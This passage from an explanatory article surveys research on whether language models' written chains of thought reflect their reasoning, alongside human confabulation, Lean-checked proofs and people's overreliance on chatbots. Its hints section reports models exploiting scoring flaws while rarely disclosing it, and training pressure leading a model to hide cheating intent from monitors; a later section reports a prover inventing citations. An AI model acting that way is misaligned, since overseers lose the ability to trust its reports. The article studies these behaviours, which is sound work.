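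The difference was larger with a more open kind of maze. The model trained on correct working solved 56.2% of these mazes, and the one trained on swapped working solved 89.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised the first model's score to 89.1% too, but the share of its correct paths that came with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

This is strong evidence that working can improve a model's answers even when it isn't about the problem. It is weaker evidence that models ignore working that is about the problem. A model trained on swapped examples can be expected to learn that the working is useless, while a model trained on correct examples may learn to rely on it. Testing this would require altering the second model's working as it writes and checking whether its path changes. The path is also a series of moves that the model writes one at a time, each depending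 on where the last one led. So even the model trained on swapped working wrote some steps whose meaning mattered, after the swapped part.

Results were largely similar when the group further trained Qwen3 8B, an existing model with 8 billion weights. The researchers didn't test frontier models, because their makers don't reveal the training data and nobody can formally check pages of ordinary prose.

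### Steps that a model can do without

Other researchers have removed or altered the steps of models that already reason in words. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used a model with 32 billion weights, trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1. Such models usually write a long exploratory section and then a short solution. The researchers filled in the exploratory section themselves with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so the model went straight to the solution.

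With a limit of 700 tokens, the model solved 51.3% of the problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition without exploring first, compared with 28.9% when it did explore. The lower score is partly due to the limit, which often cuts a model off before it finishes exploring. With around 3,500 tokens, exploring first gave better results on a single attempt. On two sets of theorems to prove in a formal language, however, the model did about as well without exploring, even with no limit, and used less than a third as many tokens.

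The title overstates the result, because the model still wrote a solution in steps. The experiment shows that the hesitations and second attempts that make a chain of thought look like deliberation are often unnecessary, but not that the model could reach answers without writing anything. Versions with 7 and 14 billion weights behaved similarly, but the researchers couldn't make the same change to closed commercial models.

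Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked at individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the text off there, asked for the final result and measured how much less probable the model's original answer had become. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is

(|a| + |b|) / 2,

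where a and b are the two changes in probability. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they aren't. The step then scores (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The second test catches steps that matter but repeat something the model has already written.

The researchers, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps hardly changed Nemotron's accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The content of some steps, or at least the numbers in them, therefore matters a great deal to the answer.

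Some of the decorative steps were checks on earlier steps. When those earlier steps contained mistakes, a model could write a correct check and still give the wrong answer. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it follow the check, which worked in at most about half of these cases.

A low score doesn't always mean that a step was for show. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total hasn't changed the answer, but the second addition was still a real check. The researchers also prompt the model for its answer straight after the step, so they miss any step that only affects what the model writes next, such as one that leads it to give up on a bad approach. They acknowledge that their score doesn't capture every way a step can affect the answer. A good test of a "wait" would be to delete it, let the model continue and see how often it reaches a different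 answer.

The study covered eleven open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, and no closed ones. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though not consistently. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those about small open models, may not hold for the newest commercial models.

### Hints and shortcuts that go unmentioned

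Even if every step mattered, the chain of thought could omit something that mattered more. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hint's answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

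Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The rates varied widely with the kind of hint, and Brauer and colleagues describe them as often below 20% but substantially higher in some settings. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The Anthropic researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks the flaw appeared in their written steps in fewer than 2% of cases.

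Training can make such omissions more common. An OpenAI study by Bowen Baker and others, which Brauer and colleagues cite, found that strong pressure to write acceptable reasoning can lead a model to keep cheating and hide its intent. Someone who read only the reasoning might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

These results come from large commercial developers, so they aren't peculiar to small models. They show that a chain of thought isn't a complete record of the model's reasoning, and that training can change what that record includes independently of what the model does. But the written steps may still affect some answers. A model might follow a hint on one question and rely on its written arithmetic on the next.

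Brauer and colleagues also cite work by Scott Emmons and others, who argue that a model has trouble hiding its reasoning from a monitor when the task is hard enough to require written steps. This fits the theory about long chains. If a model has to write down the order of the cups after each move, the order must appear in the text in some form. But a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without written steps, so the text may not show that it used the hint.

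Readers tend to trust the written steps anyway. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which their group showed people a model's answers with or without its reasoning. People were more likely to accept an answer when they saw the reasoning, whether or not the answer was correct.

### Approximate retrieval

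Kambhampati compares written steps to mumbling because he thinks that models work by "approximate retrieval". On this hypothesis, the steps fill the model's context with text that makes a correct answer more probable, and they can do so without describing how the model reaches it. Kambhampati and colleagues put this in terms of an addition, A, to a prompt, T. For some additions,

P(the model solves T given T + A) > P(the model solves T given T alone),

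and training teaches the model to write such additions for itself. Nothing in the formula requires A to make sense to a person.

The hypothesis explains several otherwise puzzling results. Writing dots or irrelevant working can help a model. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its scores initially fell when DeepSeek tried to make its steps more readable. Models trained on complicated mazes can fail on trivial ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave a maze-trained model 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal, it solved five. These grids would have been the easiest for a model that had learned the A* method, but they looked nothing like the training examples.

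The hypothesis is harder to reconcile with intermediate results that a model can't have retrieved. In the equations that Brauer and colleagues used, the value of d depends on numbers that appear only in the question, yet it turned up in the models' activity, and replacing that activity often changed the answer. Wu and colleagues' small network followed chains of variables in programs it hadn't been trained on, and inserting a different number at the right place changed its answer as predicted. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the steps that scored highest in the Northeastern and Berkeley study, because replacing 42 with 43 in a step shouldn't make much difference if the step only jogged the model's memory.

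Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieves small pieces, such as how to multiply by 14, and puts them together. But if "approximate retrieval" includes applying a remembered procedure to new numbers, it no longer conflicts with the view that models reason. If the term excludes this, the experiments with equations and variables are good evidence that models do more than approximate retrieval.

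Kambhampati's group also makes a more modest claim, which the evidence supports better. They argue that the text needn't have any meaning that people can interpret, and that readers shouldn't rely on it to judge whether an answer is right. They say their main concern is whether the text leads logically to the solution, not whether the reasoning is like a person's.

### Stockings, faces and reasons

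People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable as well. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of shoppers, so position had a large effect. No one mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked.

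Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by thinking of a plausible cause rather than by observing what happened in their minds. They pointed out that onlookers who know only the circumstances tend to suggest the same causes. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on three of the fifteen pairs used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at most 26% of these swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features, such as earrings, that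 only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggested an explanation for such behaviour in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), arguing that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and assess others' arguments. If so, people would find support for what they already think more readily than they would look for faults in it, and they should reason better when they argue with someone who disagrees. Mercier and Sperber cite studies of Wason's card puzzle, including one in which 9% of people working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it.

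Mercier later worked with Johansson, Hall and Emmanuel Trouche on an experiment that combined the two ideas. People solved logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. The researchers then showed them one of their own arguments as if it were somebody else's. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the weak argument they had earlier accepted as their own.

### How much the comparison narrows the gap

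The closest parallel to the stocking study is the model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. In both cases, the explanation came afterwards and was what an outsider would have guessed.

A chain of thought differs from an after-the-fact explanation because the model writes it before the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues make this distinction, citing Nisbett and Wilson only on explanations that people give afterwards and directing their criticism at the text that a model writes beforehand. A chain of thought is better compared to what a person says or writes while working. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking during a task, even though they are poor at explaining afterwards what caused their behaviour.

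In the hint experiments, Claude wrote over a thousand tokens of argument and left out the hint. That is more like the pupil with the answer key than the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right, who had no calculation to show. But the pupil would usually know what they had done and could admit it if asked, while the shoppers sincerely denied the truth. The low rates at which models mention hints don't show whether a model resembles the pupil, the shoppers, or neither.

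Mercier and Sperber's view makes human and language-model reasoning look more alike, because a text that argues for a conclusion already reached would be ordinary human reasoning. But people also use writing to reach an answer. Someone doing long division on paper subtracts from the number they have just written, and if they misread it, the error carries through to the end. Someone working out the final order of the cups with a pencil also needs each line to write the next.

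Models can depend on their writing in the same way, as the high-scoring steps show. But much of what they write has little measurable effect, and they sometimes write a correct check and then disregard it, as people do when they check their work carelessly. None of these studies altered people's working line by line, so they don't show whether people write a smaller proportion of steps that have little effect. Human confabulation removes a reason to think that models don't reason, but it does little to show that they reason as people do, since a shopper and a model can both give false accounts of quite different processes.

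## Reasoning divided among people, models and software

Someone who works out the order of the cups with a pencil does part of the work on paper. Language models also get help, from people and from programs that run code, search the web or check proofs. When people, models and software solve a problem together, a reader can't tell from the solution alone which of them did the reasoning.

*AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for turning written proofs into code, defines an agent as a pair,

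A = ⟨M, H⟩,

where M is the language model and H is its scaffold, the software that carries out the actions the model proposes. The scaffold determines what the model can see and remember, which tools it has and when it stops. A test score belongs to the pair, which is why GPT-6.2 Astra could have two different scores on ARC-AGI-3. To find out how much each part contributes, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

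### Proving a theorem with Lean

In the programming language Lean, a proof is code, and a small trusted program checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of proving that b = a from the assumption that a = b. If a model offers the assumption itself as the proof, Lean returns an error because the two sides are in the wrong order. If the model then applies the rule that an equality can be reversed, the proof passes. A writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and fill the gap later, but the proof isn't finished until every "sorry" is replaced.

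*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean. The model edits a draft proof, Lean checks it, and any error message goes into the model's next turn. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that draft. A fuller version keeps a pool of drafts, uses a cheaper model to rank them, and can send gaps to AlphaProof, an earlier system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean.

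One of the problems it solved, number 125 in a catalogue of Erdős problems, had been open since 1996. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and B the numbers whose base-4 form does (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem is whether sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is. Up to N, there are roughly N^0.63 numbers in A and N^0.5 in B, which gives about N^1.13 pairs. That is more than N, but counting pairs doesn't settle the question because many of them could have the same sum.

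After five minutes of written reasoning, the model answered no. It drafted a proof with four parts and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three in ten minutes but failed on the last, which contained most of the difficulty. The model described this part as "too monolithic" and broke it into smaller claims. The new plan was to find a power of 3 close to a power of 4 and show that the sums leave a gap there. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85, so no sum lies between 206 and 243. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved all six parts of the new draft, and the complete proof passed the final check.

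People still had to make sure the Lean statement meant what mathematicians intended. The original problem specified only "density", which has several technical meanings. The researchers settled on one after the system had proved a version based on another.

The full system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then reran those nine with simpler scaffolds and with other models. The basic loop also solved all nine, though the full system was two to five times cheaper on two. Smaller Gemini models in the basic loop and AlphaProof by itself solved none. So the choice of model mattered more than the full system's extra components. But every version had Lean, so the comparison doesn't show what Gemini could have proved without it.

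### Guesses and guarantees

Subbarao Kambhampati's group had proposed this kind of arrangement for planning problems. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a model suggests plans and outside programs test them. The paper does not ascribe to the models "any planning or verification abilities". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) extends the idea to OpenAI's o1. The outside programs make the combined system sound, meaning that any answer it returns is correct, and the model only has to supply guesses.

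The failures of AlphaProof Nexus support Kambhampati's point about soundness. In many failed drafts, the model left the whole difficulty in a single unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so even when the prompt told it not to. Other drafts relied on results that the model had made up but attributed to the mathematical literature. A hurried reader might have accepted such a draft, but it wouldn't count as a proof in Lean.

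However, soundness isn't enough to prove a theorem, since a program that never returns an answer is also sound. Lean could reject a bad step in problem 125, but it couldn't suggest looking for powers of 3 near powers of 4, and the smaller models had the same checker and proved nothing. Error messages also have to be interpreted. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that failing to prove a statement in Lean isn't evidence that the statement is false, since the search may fail for technical reasons. In *OpenProver* (2026), a similar system, the model can respond to an error by repairing the code or by going back to repair the plain-language argument. Adding a checker doesn't resolve the earlier disagreement about approximate retrieval, because Kambhampati can still say that the model's suggestions are very good guesses retrieved from text about similar problems.

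Human mathematicians also rely on outside checks, from colleagues who read their drafts and referees who review their papers for journals. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that a Lean proof provides much more certainty than journals normally demand. Needing a checker doesn't show that the real reasoning happened elsewhere, since the same would then be true of most published mathematicians. The comparison isn't exact, because a mathematician usually finds many mistakes before anyone else sees the work, whereas Gemini got a report from Lean after every turn.

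A person can also check a model's work in place of Lean. In September 2025, Aaronson described telling GPT-5 how he knew its answer was wrong, and it tried again (quoted in Willison, 2025). This went on for a few rounds, "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague".

### Otto's notebook

If neither the model nor the checker could have produced a proof alone, perhaps the two reasoned together. An argument about people in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) would allow this. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Giving a shape a quarter turn takes about a second in the head but only about 0.3 seconds with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to position it.

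Suppose a player had a brain implant that turned the shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button does the same job, and that the only difference, its being outside the skull, can't matter by itself. More generally, they hold that if something outside the head does what would count as part of thinking if it happened inside, it is part of thinking.

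They extended the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features that make this plausible:

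- Otto consults the notebook whenever it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past. (They are less sure that this one is necessary.)

The main objection is that a thing can cause thinking without being part of it. Coffee, for example, may help someone find a proof without doing any of the reasoning. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa developed this objection in "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter of the collection *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010). On their view, Otto's thinking begins when he reads his notebook.

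Clark and Chalmers considered describing such cases as a series of inputs and actions, with all the thinking in between. They found this needlessly complicated, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to go to the address in her memory. Their principle also gives no reason to count coffee as part of someone's reasoning, because what caffeine does wouldn't count as reasoning even inside the brain. But to apply the principle, people must first agree on which processes would count as thinking if they were in the head. Those who disagree about whether a language model reasons disagree about exactly that, so they can't use the principle to settle it.

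The philosopher Brie Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's claim that some mental processing happens outside the brain from their claim that some beliefs are stored there, and calls the second more contentious. Only the first is needed to count a proof checker such as Lean as part of a model's reasoning. If a network ran Lean's checks in its own layers, researchers would count them as part of how it reached the proof. Under Clark and Chalmers's principle, running the checks in a separate program shouldn't change that, so the reasoner would be the model and Lean together. The same principle allows a single piece of reasoning to be partly a person's and partly a model's, in which case it doesn't fall wholly on either side of the line.

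### Who proved the spanning tree theorem

One example of this division of work comes from theoretical computer science. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. "Linear time" means the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means the method makes no random choices.

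Aaronson explains that the best earlier method without randomness took time proportional to n × α(n), where α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. A method that used randomness already ran in linear time. Removing the α(n) factor without randomness had been a major open problem for decades, and Dana Moshkovitz, who also worked on unique games, had spent about two years on it.

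Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own work as carefully verifying the result, then simplifying and clarifying it.

Verifying a proof is reasoning even on Boghossian's strict account. The three researchers had to judge that each step followed from earlier ones, and colleagues can hold them responsible if one doesn't. They didn't have to find the steps, which people had failed to do for decades. People who agree on what happened can still disagree about who deserves the credit. Someone who thinks of reasoning mainly as discovery will give most of it to Astra, while someone who thinks of reasoning as understanding why a conclusion follows can give it to the researchers.

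Other researchers divide the work less clearly. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper from the same month on connecting points into a tree with close to the least total length, includes a note that its authors developed the main ideas "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra" and checked everything themselves. If an idea developed over several exchanges, there may be no correct answer to whose idea it was, as can happen when two people work together.

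In both papers, people checked the model's output before accepting it. That makes the model more like a colleague than like Otto's notebook, which he trusts automatically.

### Adopting answers without checking

Many people trust a chatbot in much the way Otto trusts his notebook. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The experiments used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, such as one about a colony that doubles in size every day.

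Some participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. They asked it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when it gave right answers and 15 points lower when it gave wrong ones. Using it also made people more confident, even after mistakes. Kyle Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

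Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with handing over a limited task, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but still decides which sum to do. However, following a chatbot's answer isn't always careless, since a person who expects it to be right more often than they are has a good reason to do so. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback raised the rate at which they rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Shaw cautions that structured puzzles in a controlled setting don't show how people use AI in everyday life.

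A second set of experiments tested whether people admit that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time. When the advice appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, the figures were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

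In another experiment, AI advice lowered the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering paid off only if they had a better than even chance of being right. With AI advice, their average confidence was 73.5, but they were right only 17% of the time. Answering made sense given that confidence, so their mistake was trusting the advice too much.

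Participants' trust in the AI advice may have been reasonable. They didn't know that the questions were chosen to mislead the model, and several leading models often answered all but the hardest one correctly. None of the five experiments compared AI advice with advice from a person, so they can't show whether people would have trusted a confident friend as much. The questions also tested memory for films rather than the ability to work something out. Still, deciding whether you know enough to answer is part of good reasoning, and people did it much worse when an AI answer was available.

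### Writing that becomes more alike

The line could also blur if people come to write and argue more like models. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without help from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The model's help made different writers' essays more alike in vocabulary and ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarises similar findings for fiction, where ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike.

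It also cites Zhivar Sourati and others' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that the wording became more uniform but the core content stayed the same. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), from the same group, reports that differences in the complexity of online writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT came out. When the researchers had models polish people's texts, the style became more uniform but the meaning survived, so the argument was still the writer's own.

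The change has differed between groups of researchers. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compared researchers' abstracts with versions that GPT had revised. After ChatGPT's release, abstracts by men who used GPT became closer to its style, but those by women who used it showed no significant trend. Among GPT users, abstracts by both native and non-native English speakers became closer to its style.

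Some of this may not be a change in human writing. The AI-detection method in *The Shrinking Landscape* works best on texts that a model mostly wrote. If people post more model-written text, the average text will move towards model output even if nobody writes differently when working alone. There is also less evidence about argument than about style. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly measured words or ideas, and hadn't measured features such as the depth of an argument. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a finding that AI help can steer writers towards viewpoints the model favours, which could change what people believe without changing how they reason.

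Most of these studies therefore show that a model's help changes the products of human reasoning. To show that reasoning itself has changed, researchers would have to test people after taking the model away. A few studies come closer to doing this. Shaw and Nave cite research from 2025 in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to an AI system during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students with access to generative AI spent less time on math problems and retained less of what they studied, a loss that calculators and search engines hadn't caused.

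These effects on people last, but they are changes in skills and knowledge, not necessarily in how people reason. A student who has practised less may use the same methods as before and make more mistakes. Researchers could test whether people are starting to reason more like models by giving heavy chatbot users unfamiliar problems to solve alone and checking whether their mistakes have become more like those of models.
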